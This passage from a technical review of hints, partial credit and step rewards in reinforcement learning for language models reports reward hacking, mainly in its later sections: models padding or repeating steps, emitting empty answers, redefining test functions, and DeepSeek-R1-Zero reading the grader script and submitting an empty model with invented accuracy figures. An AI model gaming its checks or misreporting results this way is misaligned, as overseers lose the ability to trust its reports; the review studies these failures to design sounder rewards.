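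Xia and colleagues instead train a second model to write hints. It reads the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and proposes four hints. The first model then tries the question eight times with each hint. The hint-writer earns more when these attempts are a mixture of successes and failures, and less when the successes depend heavily on the hint. Xia and colleagues call this dependence *hint reliance*, and define it for an answer as

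log P(answer, given question and hint) − log P(answer, given question alone)

An answer that is ten times as likely with the hint as without it has a reliance of 2.3. The unaided success rate is provably at least the hinted rate multiplied by e^(−r), where r is the average reliance over correct hinted answers. If the model succeeds 20% of the time with a hint and the average reliance is 2.3, it must succeed at least 2% of the time without one.

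The same result sets a minimum on how much successes rely on a hint, on average. A hint that raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.2 must have an average reliance of at least log 200, or 5.3. In training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the answer, which makes the penalty mild. For a 500-token answer, a reliance of 5.3 reduces the hint-writer's reward by less than 4%. The penalty therefore falls mainly on hints that lead to solutions the model would hardly ever write by itself.

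Both teams trained on the same 15,000 questions and tested without hints on six sets of mathematics problems, including the American competitions AIME and AMC. Xia and colleagues took their comparison figures from the earlier paper. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Training method | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
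| None | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| Imitating solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 8.2 | 23.2 | 41.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with one rollout replaced by DeepSeek-R1's solution | 14.7 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 41.0 | 68.5 |
| Self-written hints | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Trained hint-writer, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 | – |
| Trained hint-writer | 24.6 | 44.2 | – |

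Self-written hints beat plain GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points, and the trained hint-writer beat it by 2.7 and 3.1 points. On two test sets outside mathematics, the hint-writer's gains were 2.2 and 3.6 points. These improvements are modest, and both teams reported results from whichever checkpoint of each model scored best on the test problems.

The comparisons also matched training steps, not computing time. Self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as plain GRPO on the 7B model, and the hint-writer took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per step. A faster version of self-hinting, which chooses the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long but gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

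### Taking the help away

Self-written hints phase out without a set schedule, because the program first tries each question without a hint and stops giving hints for it once the model can solve it. Liao and colleagues found that the number of hinted questions fell during training on the Llama model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also adjusts help based on failures, revealing a little more of the solution after each unsuccessful pass. It keeps a guided answer only if it scores higher than every unguided attempt.

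Baidu used a timetable for ERNIE 5.0, its model for text, images, video and audio. The program attaches the first part of a recorded line of reasoning to the question and shows less of it as training proceeds:

fraction shown = starting fraction × e^(−k × step × s)

Here k sets how fast the hint shrinks, and s is the model's score on that question before reinforcement learning. If k is 0.01, a question with a score of 0.5 has 61% of its original hint left after 100 steps, and one with a score of 0.1 has 90%. If the score is 0, the hint never gets shorter, so the model would never practice without help on the questions where it needs help most.

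Baidu compared the finished model with other leading models on a wide range of text, image and audio benchmarks. Its more detailed analyses covered two other design choices, so it reported no figure for the effect of the hints alone.

Keeping the hints throughout training can do harm. In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems in several languages, with a fixed portion of a worked solution in every prompt. It earned more reward during training than a model trained with plain GRPO, as expected given its easier questions. But it did worse on the test, where it had no hints, and its answers became longer and more repetitive.

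Fan and colleagues then shortened the hints gradually and removed them sooner for languages where the model was already succeeding. They counted an answer only if it was correct and in the language of the question. By this measure, the model scored 28.6% on one benchmark and 15.6% on another, compared with 26.3% and 13.9% for the best method without hints.

Hint schedules can also fail. *ADHint* (2025) reports that, in a run with a commonly used schedule, the model's output became sharply more random late in training and performance collapsed. To address this, *ADHint* sets the length of each hint by the difficulty of the question.

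### Where the gain comes from

A designer who gives a model a hint and also trains it to reproduce the hint's text changes two things at once. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) separates these changes by comparing eleven training variants on visual mathematics. Each variant started from the same 2B model and trained for 500 steps on 20,830 problems that the model rarely solved. At the start of training with plain GRPO, every attempt failed in 85% to 97% of groups.

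Three variants began rollouts with part of a reference solution. The share of rollouts with this hint fell from 95% to 5% over the first 300 steps and then to zero. Two of the three also had an extra loss term that trained the model to assign high probability to the hint's words. The table gives accuracy in percent for these three and four of the others.

| Variant | 800 hardest problems | New, computer-generated problems |
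|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| Hints only | 51.4 | 31.2 |
| Hints and a small extra loss | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| Hints and twice that loss | 52.4 | 32.9 |
| Hints and imitation of a larger model | 49.4 | 30.8 |
| Separate value network, usual loss | 39.2 | 27.0 |
| Separate value network, better loss | 53.6 | 31.9 |

The three hint variants beat plain GRPO by 10.4 to 11.4 points on the hardest problems. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the extra loss had no measurable effect there. The gain came from exploration, because rollouts started where success was likely.

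Fu ran each variant only once. In earlier work, repeated runs of plain GRPO had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A ten-point gap is therefore probably real, but the smaller differences on the new problems are less certain. A value network with a better loss also did at least as well without hints.

In an earlier round of the same project, hints gave no advantage. About 77% of groups failed at the start, and this fell to roughly 30% during training, so plain GRPO already had plenty to learn from. Hints seem worth using mainly when almost every group fails.

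The hint variants did worse than plain GRPO on another set of problems, scoring 15.7% to 21.3% against 27.6%. Fu's explanation is that this set is mostly four-option questions, where every variant is close to guessing and a model that tries to reason may do worse than one that just names a letter. This is plausible, but Fu has not yet tested it by scoring the four-option questions separately from the rest.

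### Is a hint safer than a shaping reward?

Hints avoid one danger of shaping rewards. They leave the verifier's reward unchanged, so there is no bonus for the model to collect repeatedly, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. But the model now earns its reward on a different task, answering the question with the hint in view.

Agrawal and colleagues show with a small example that the best policy with hints can differ from the best policy without them. Suppose a model can either work carefully, which succeeds 30% of the time with or without a hint, or follow a shortcut that always succeeds with the hint and never without it. Training with hints favours the shortcut, which fails at test time, when there is no hint. If only some rollouts include the hint, the shortcut still earns more reward until their share falls to 30%. By then the model may seldom work carefully, and it can recover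 only if it still sometimes does.

Moving the starting point back along the lock did not have this problem, because the agent practised in states it would also meet without help. A language model's state includes the prompt, so putting a hint in the prompt makes every training state differ from every state at test time. A designer can instead put the opening lines of a solution at the start of the model's answer. The model then continues from states it could have reached unaided, but it gets no practice at writing the opening lines.

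Proponents of hints assume that solving a problem with a hint is similar enough to solving it without one for learning to carry over. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on problems that each model had failed 64 times in a row, using their own versions of three earlier hint methods. With a 7B model, the three methods averaged 28.4% to 30.3% on other mathematics tests, compared with 27.8% for plain GRPO. With 3B and 1.5B models, two of the three scored 0.1 to 1.2 points below plain GRPO. These drops are small and come from single runs, so they are weak evidence that smaller models transfer less.

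One possible remedy is to generate answers with the hint but remove it from the input when updating the model. *Beacon* (2026) does this with hints from a stronger model, so that the model being trained doesn't rely on them. Without a further correction, the update treats a guided answer as if the model had written it unaided. Agrawal and colleagues found that this could make training collapse, and in Liao and colleagues' test it lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%.

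Agrawal and colleagues correct the mismatch by weighting each guided answer by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.2, the average weight is 0.005 for successes and 1.25 for failures. In its exact form, the correction gives the same average update as training without hints. The model therefore learns no faster on average, but it learns a little from most groups instead of a lot from one in 63.

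The training program applies the correction one token at a time and limits its size, so guided successes probably keep much more credit than this. The corrected method averaged 31.7% on the 7B model and also beat plain GRPO on both smaller ones. But on the 3B model it barely improved on the hard training problems, solving 1.3% of them unaided, while the uncorrected methods solved 4.5% to 6.1%. What the uncorrected methods learned about those problems helped less on other tests.

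### Copying and faulty checkers

Researchers have measured reliance on hints more directly than any other risk. Xia and colleagues found that this reliance rose steadily when they rewarded the hint-writer only for producing mixed groups, but stayed low when they added the penalty. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that updates from hinted attempts directly train the model to solve questions with hints.

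Copying without understanding is harder to measure. *ADHint* attributes it partly to putting hinted and unhinted rollouts in the same group. If four hinted rollouts succeed and four unhinted ones fail, each hinted rollout scores 0.5 above the group average and each unhinted one 0.5 below. Training then pushes the model towards the style of the hinted rollouts, including whatever they took from the hint.

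Xia and colleagues' penalty made hints shorter and less like worked solutions. In one example, the hint-writer trained with the penalty suggested describing a moving point by a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, while the one trained without the penalty set up the coordinates and equations.

Another of their hints, however, nearly gives away the answer. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint gives the result as "just above 25". Xia and colleagues reject hints that leak the answer, but a model could guess 25 from this one without doing any geometry. A verifier that checks only the final number would give that guess full reward.

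A hint can therefore make a weakness in the verifier easier to reach, just as the shaping reward in NetHack helped the agent find the hallucination trick. This risk has been measured the least. A direct test would compare how often the verifier accepts unsound answers with and without hints. Fu came closest to such a test by checking one hint variant after training. Guessing could have earned at most 8.7% on the hard problems, but the model scored 48.9% in that check, and its correct answers contained several steps of reasoning. About three points of its score came from test problems that shared a template with training problems.

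Fu also found an error in the opposite direction. The training reward accepted answers only in a set format, and by that standard the untrained model solved 3.5% of the original problems. When Fu scored the same answers by their meaning, the model solved 43.4%. The model could already answer many of the questions that seemed to need a hint, so a designer should read some of the failed attempts before adding any help.

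## Partial credit and step-by-step rewards for language models

A hint in the prompt helps a model reach a correct answer, but a wrong answer still gets no reward. A designer can instead reward the parts of an answer that are correct. Researchers call such a reward *dense*, as opposed to sparse.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys where such rewards come from. A program can earn part of the reward for each unit test (a small automatic check) it passes. Designers can also reward similarity to a target, such as how closely a program's structure matches that of a reference solution. They can use simple pattern matching to award a bonus for the required format, and some add a bonus for length.

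A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each intermediate step of an answer. Developers train it on solutions whose steps people have marked as right or wrong. They can label a step more cheaply by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often it succeeds, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones.

A format bonus may belong in the task reward, since the designer wants readable answers even from a competent model. A bonus for length, or for getting the third step right, is only a hint.

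### Teaching a model what it rarely does

Partial credit should let a model improve before its first complete success. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this in August 2026 on tasks where they could measure how often each model succeeded before training. In one task, the model had to produce a film quotation of 68 characters. The sparse reward required the whole quotation. The dense reward used *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another:

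reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

If the target were "box of chocolates", a model that left off the final letter would earn 1 − 1/17, or about 0.94. The table shows how often each model produced the full quotation.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | more than 98% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
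| Qwen2, 1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The dense reward helped most when a model succeeded occasionally, but too seldom to learn much from those successes alone. The 8B model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and learned nothing from either reward. Clay and colleagues attribute this to its starting success rate of zero, but a dense reward is supposed to help even before the first success. Long answers may be part of the reason, because a 680-character answer can earn at most 0.1, however much of the quotation it contains.

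Edit distance also weakened the incentive to get the quotation exactly right, because a near miss already earned almost the full reward. Clay and colleagues had taught some models the quotation beforehand, and one of these matched it less often after training on edit distance than after training on the sparse reward.

They also trained a 7B model on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions lie on two lines, with 67 on one and 51 on the other. The point (0, 0) is on both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A larger model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the point counted twice. The milestones earned rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the right answer earned 1. Later milestones earned more to keep the model from learning to complete only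 the easy early ones.

Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with the sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, while training with the milestones raised it to 92.2%. Some correct solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

Clay and colleagues also tested models they had trained to avoid the target. None of these models produced it, whichever reward they received. On the competition problem, one such model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt can earn without the right answer. The model had relearned something, but the average does not show how much, because the scoring rule also gave 0.6 to any attempt that answered 118.

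Clay and colleagues present these results as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do. The evidence supports the narrower claim that dense rewards made rare successes common and taught one model intermediate steps. No model went from never succeeding to succeeding.

The milestones also required a full solution to this one problem, whereas ordinary training uses thousands of problems. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many kinds of step reward it tried worked, with three sizes of model. These rewards used rules, a judging model and measures of the model's uncertainty. The criteria for a good step differed greatly between linear algebra and logic.

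### Why extra steps earn extra reward

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.8 to every correct step, and an answer's value is the sum of its step scores. A five-step solution earns 4, and the same solution padded to ten correct steps earns 8. A language model can collect more reward immediately by repeating a correct sentence, whereas the bicycle agent had to ride half a lap before it could collect its bonus again.

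*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given once for each milestone cannot accumulate in this way, though it can still change which attempts score best. A bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

Several teams have seen language models exploit shaped rewards. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models could get very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward from a process reward model rose quickly while the answers became repetitive and accuracy fell. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes a model that responded to a length bonus by writing identical steps, which could permanently ruin a training run. The developers switched to giving half the bonus at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, with no bonus for answers padded with blank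 lines.

Rewards for closeness to a target have the same weakness if they count only matches. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, and the model learned to list many words, which raised the chance that some would match. The developers therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty for extra words. If the reference has three words and the model lists 12, the three penalties they tried would multiply the reward by 0.10, 0.25 or 0.44.

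Penalizing one exploit can also lead to another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points that human critics had made. The model wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to a measure that also penalized unmatched points, the model began repeating identical critiques late in training. They then had to instruct the judging model to check for repetition.

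Averaging the step scores does not solve the problem either. An answer with one wrong step out of four has 75% of its steps right, but if the model splits the three correct steps into nine, that rises to 90%. *ScalePRM* (2025) called this "step inflation" and found it when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Another version divided the reward by the number of steps, and the model put its entire solution into one step to get a perfect score. In a third exploit, the model added a different problem to the end of its answer, and the reward model graded that one instead.

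These accounts come from developers explaining why they changed a reward, so they show how padding arises but not how often.

### Valuing an answer by its weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to summing the scores of individual steps. Developers who use a process reward model to choose the best of several finished answers usually judge each answer by its lowest-scoring step, since one error can spoil a proof. When they train with the same model, they normally add the scores up.

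One answer from their training runs shows the difference. It has three planning steps followed by six solving steps, and the process reward model marked down four of the solving steps.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from this step on | Value under the lowest-score rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
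| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step rewards are summed, training makes the planning steps more likely and the solving steps less likely. A model that stopped after planning would get a total reward of 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything.

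The lowest-score rule gives the lowest step score to the step that received it and to every step before it, and gives later steps zero. Adding easy steps cannot raise the lowest score, so padding does not increase the reward. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation that gives the most weight to the lowest scores.

Training that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25. Training that used the lowest step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the accuracy of all-or-nothing rewards in about 30% as many. But the runs that used only step scores all failed eventually, the main one at training step 270. The models had learned to give empty answers or to write only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Because the answers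 had almost no other steps, there was little to bring the lowest score down.

Cheng and colleagues prevented this by using the real answers for a tenth of the problems, about 800 of 8,000. On their main 7B model, the mixture averaged 53.3% over five mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for all-or-nothing rewards and 49.3% for step scores alone. Most of that gain came from AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the others 60%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged only 0.6 points more than all-or-nothing rewards. The gains on a second 7B model were spread more evenly, so the method probably does help, but by less than the five-point gain over all-or-nothing rewards on the main model.

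### Paying for progress

Another fix is to score each step by how much it raises the chance of reaching a correct answer, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) do in *Rewarding Progress*. A step that raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.50 earns 0.20, and one that lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25 earns −0.05. They add this score to the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

A separate model, the *prover*, estimates the chance of success by trying to finish the solution from each point. If the model in training served as its own prover, the extra reward would add nothing, because standard training already estimates how much each step changes that model's chances. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from almost any point, so every step looks equally good.

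A moderately better prover is more informative. Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time after one step and 6% after another. A prover that takes the best of four tries succeeds 8% and 22% of the time from the same points, so the difference is easier to see. Even a prover weaker than the model in training can help if it is sensitive to different steps.

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues reported that progress rewards raised the test accuracy of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than seven percentage points over outcome rewards. Training with progress rewards also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier attempts to use automatically trained process reward models in reinforcement learning had gained only one or two points.

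They also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If the prover succeeds 90% of the time, five rephrasings would earn 4.5 under that scheme but nothing under the progress reward, because rephrasing doesn't change the prover's chance of success.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* uses a similar idea without a prover. Its "Delta" method replaces each step's score with the difference between neighbouring scores, so most scores cancel when added up over a whole answer. Its "Clip" method caps high scores so most steps earn zero and only poor ones lose reward. Both methods reduced the exploitation.

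Setlur and colleagues connect their reward to potential functions. The chance that a fixed prover succeeds depends only on the question and what the model has written so far, so it can serve as a potential. When γ is 1, the reward for each step is the change in potential.

However, their training method does not add up these rewards over the rest of the answer. In potential-based shaping, any later fall in potential also counts against the step that raised it. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with only the change it produces, plus the model's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 60% chance of success and the prover's chance unchanged, while another leaves the model with a 50% chance but raises the prover's by 20 percentage points. With equal weights, the steps score 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours the step that leaves the model less likely to succeed,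 a reversal that a true potential could not cause.

Later potential-based methods depart from the theorem in other ways. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that, for language models, the theorem still requires the shaping discount to match the task's discount and the final potential to be zero. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately varies the discount with length to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress, so its reward favors brevity.

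*TACO* (2026) rewards a model's tool use by the change in correctness from before to after. This reward has the form the theorem requires, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so *TACO* presents the theorem as an argument for the design rather than a guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. A training program could handle this with Devlin and Kudenko's method for changing potentials.

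### Do denser rewards reduce reward hacking?

Many people expect partial credit and step-by-step rewards to reduce cheating, because they think a reward that checks more of the work leaves less room to cheat. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published in November 2026, tested this on programming problems with a 4B model. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. One version of the reward required passing every test, and the other was proportional to the number of tests passed.

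Hacking took over slightly later with the proportional reward, but the delay was not statistically significant. By the end, the two rewards had led to nearly the same amount of hacking, and honest performance was only slightly better with the proportional one. The researchers ran each setup only ten times, so they could have missed a modest difference.

The models found the hack at about the same time under both rewards. The delay came afterwards, because early hacks stood out less from honest attempts that had earned partial credit. If a cheating attempt is the only one in a group of eight to earn any reward, its advantage is 2.65, as before. If the other seven earn 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for the tests they pass, its advantage is only 1.67. Training then strengthens the hack more slowly, but the hack still earns the highest reward.

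Code that merely compiled earned a sixth of the full reward in the standard setup, so the comparison was not quite between dense and sparse rewards. In two runs with the proportional reward, one of them without any loophole, the model's answers suddenly grew longer until they hit the length limit. The researchers saw no such growth with all-or-nothing rewards.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found something similar in small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wants. In one, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, stepped on and off a single tile. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores. Dividing the credit more finely among a model's actions did not fix this, because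 the models settled on a locally rewarding routine before they had found the intended one.

### All-or-nothing rewards are exploited too

If partial credit were the main cause of reward hacking, models trained only on final results should rarely hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. The models could use tools and could also take shortcuts, such as reading files meant for the grader or skipping a required step. Thaman counted these shortcuts separately from whether the final result was correct.

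DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards that a program could verify from the complete answer. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts.

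In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures.

The comparison does not show that all-or-nothing rewards caused the difference. Thaman calls it observational because V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, including V3's training on example answers. The exact rates also need caution, because V3's reported rates for the groups of tasks range from 0.4% to 0.8%, while a single exploit should amount to more than 1% of any group. Thaman describes 60 scored steps for each model in each of four groups, plus 35 chains of tasks. The large overall gap is more believable than these small figures. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that rely more on reinforcement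 learning for reasoning also have higher exploit rates.

Thaman also cites a 2025 study in which Anthropic examined its own production training. A model learned to hack its reward in coding environments where it could use tools, and this affected its behaviour elsewhere.

A designer who finds an exploit can check whether it would still earn reward without the partial credit. Repeating a correct step would earn nothing under an all-or-nothing reward, so the shaping is at fault. Redefining the tests or inventing results that nobody checks would still earn full marks, so those exploits have another cause.

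The designer has to protect the check itself against such exploits. Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading files and verified each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

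## What remains after a hint is withdrawn

Thaman's restrictions on what models could read and edit protected the task reward from cheating. When a hint is at fault, the designer can more simply withdraw it before training ends, usually by annealing it. The argument for annealing is that the hint leads the agent early in training to behaviour that earns task reward, and that only the task reward acts on the agent once the hint's weight is zero. By this argument, the final policy is as good as if the agent had never needed the hint.

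The first step holds for any hint that works. The other two depend on how training proceeds.

### What annealing assumes

Annealing may leave the agent little time to unlearn behaviour that the hint rewarded. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps. An agent that waits at a halfway point earns a hint of 1 per step, or 100 in total, while an agent that goes straight to the goal earns a task reward of 10 and almost none of the hint. If the hint has weight w and the task reward has weight 1 − w, going to the goal earns more only when w is below 1/11. If w falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds of training, waiting earns more during the first 909 rounds, and the agent has only the last 91 to unlearn it.

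A hint can also keep affecting training after its weight is set to zero. With γ at 0.99, a hint of 0.1 per step adds about 10 to the value of every state. If the designer removes the hint suddenly, the value network's estimates stay too high for a while. Every action then looks 0.1 worse than it should, and training discourages whatever the agent does, including the right actions. Programs that store past experience have a similar problem if they also store the old rewards, because the agent keeps learning from the withdrawn hint. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and finds that the relationship between the speed of change and the stability of learning is still unresolved.

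Training with a hint for a long time may leave the agent with little variety in its behaviour. Suppose that when the hint is withdrawn, a language model uses the better of two methods in only one attempt in 1,000. With eight rollouts per question, fewer than 1% of groups contain that method, so the task reward, now the only reward, can rarely reinforce it.

Even unlimited training does not remove a habit that leaves the task return unchanged. Suppose a hint has taught a delivery robot to follow the walls, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel. If following the walls lengthens a trip from 50 steps to 60, the discounted return falls from 0.61 to 0.55 (with γ = 0.99), so training favours the direct route. If both routes take 50 steps, the returns are equal and the robot may follow the walls forever. This is harmless unless the designer also cares about something the task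 reward leaves out, such as scratched paint.

Designers rely on habits outlasting the hint, because a hint with no lasting effect on the agent's behaviour would be useless on a hard exploration problem. Freitag and colleagues' staged training, for example, worked mainly because the agent kept the behaviour it had learned in the first stage. The designer needs the task reward to preserve useful habits and remove harmful ones, but it can do this only for habits that affect how much of that reward the agent earns.

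### Turning advice into a potential

Potential-based shaping does not need annealing, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. But people often know which actions are good without knowing how much each state is worth, and advice about actions is hard to express as a potential. Suppose a designer wants to encourage one action in one state, so she gives that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the action she recommends.

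Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to find a potential that would produce whatever extra reward the designer had in mind. Call this reward the advice, A. Their agent learns a second set of values, Φ, using −A as the reward. Once these values have settled, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

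Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left-hand side is the shaping reward, so on average the agent receives exactly the advice.

They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a reward only in the bottom right corner. The advice was a reward of 1 for every step right or down. When the agent received this advice directly, it got worse as training went on, because it had found a loop that let it keep collecting the advice, as the bicycle agent did. With the learned potential, it learned to reach the goal faster than an agent without advice. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the method succeeded reliably after about 30 attempts and beat the other kinds of shaping they tried.

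Ng and colleagues' converse gives a reason for doubt, because it implies that no method can reproduce arbitrary advice and also be safe in every task. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. With potentials for actions, the value the agent learns for each action is

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

where Φₜ is the potential at the current point in training. Harutyunyan and colleagues had used the potential from the start of training, which was zero, and concluded that the agent could ignore it. But once Φ has settled, −Φ is the total advice the agent can expect to collect. An agent that chooses the action with the highest shaped value is then maximising the task reward plus the advice, just as if the designer had added the advice directly.

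The 2015 experiments lasted only 100 attempts per run and used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice by rewarding moves away from the goal in a 2 × 2 grid, and the agent did not settle on the best policy. They then corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the agent chose an action. The corrected agent overcame the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential becomes more negative as the agent learns how much advice it will collect. Because the potential is negative, adding back its latest value subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards had added, which makes the recommended actions look worse than they are.

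### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately. When it is not exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches 0. If C is 50, the advice lasts about 50 attempts.

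The advice affects what the agent tries but never enters the Q-values, so later training has no false values to remove. PIES therefore comes close to satisfying the second step in the argument for annealing. In the 2 × 2 grid, the agent found the best policy despite bad advice. Good advice made the agent learn slightly faster in that grid and helped more in the larger grid and the pole task.

However, Behboudian and colleagues set C according to the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who knew that her advice was bad would not use it. The agent could also learn all these tasks without advice, so it could recover from bad advice once the advice had faded. On the 20-step lock, an agent that followed bad advice for 50 attempts would still know nothing about how to open it, and would then face about a million random attempts.

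### Letting task performance set the weight

A fixed schedule can't respond to how well the agent is doing. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight during training instead. Their agent maximises the task reward plus a novelty bonus, under the constraint that it must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task would. Since nobody knows that amount in advance, they train a second policy on the task reward alone and use it as the standard. The main policy learns from

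(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

When the main policy earns less task reward than the second one, α rises and the task reward counts for more. When it earns more, α falls, but not below zero. When α is 9, the task reward has ten times the weight of the bonus, but the bonus never disappears.

On a hard exploration problem, the second policy earns nothing at first, so the constraint does not restrict the bonus until the agent has some task reward to lose.

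Chen and colleagues compared methods across 61 Atari games by estimating how often a run with one method would outscore a run with another on the same game. A novelty bonus with a fixed weight beat no bonus 49% of the time, so it made no overall difference. The automatic weight beat no bonus 65% of the time and a steadily fading bonus 59% of the time. In most games α rose during training, so the bonus lost influence, as an annealing schedule assumes. In some games α fell, and in Carnival the agent's score jumped late in training as the bonus gained influence, at a point when a fading schedule would have reduced it.

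The results are less informative about hard exploration. On the games where a novelty bonus helped, the automatic weight averaged 436 relative to PPO, compared with 427 for the best fixed weight and 384 for the fading bonus. The margins of error were several hundred points, too large to show which method is best on these games.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, instead train the second policy on the hint alone and require the main policy to earn at least as much task reward as the second. They do this because a policy trained on the task reward alone is often so poor on complex robot tasks that matching it means little. With expert-written hints for 29 robot tasks, the main policy beat a policy trained only on the hint 62% of the time.

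Twelve graduate students wrote hints for a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Two of the hints had a sign error and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. In the table, a score of 1 matches a policy trained on the experts' hint, and 0 matches random movement.

| How the agent used the students' hints | Typical score | Chance of beating the hint alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hint alone | 0.44 | 50% |
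| Hint as a potential | 0.00 | 22% |
| Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan's shortened horizon | 0.00 | 33% |
| Constraint on task reward | 0.94 | 73% |

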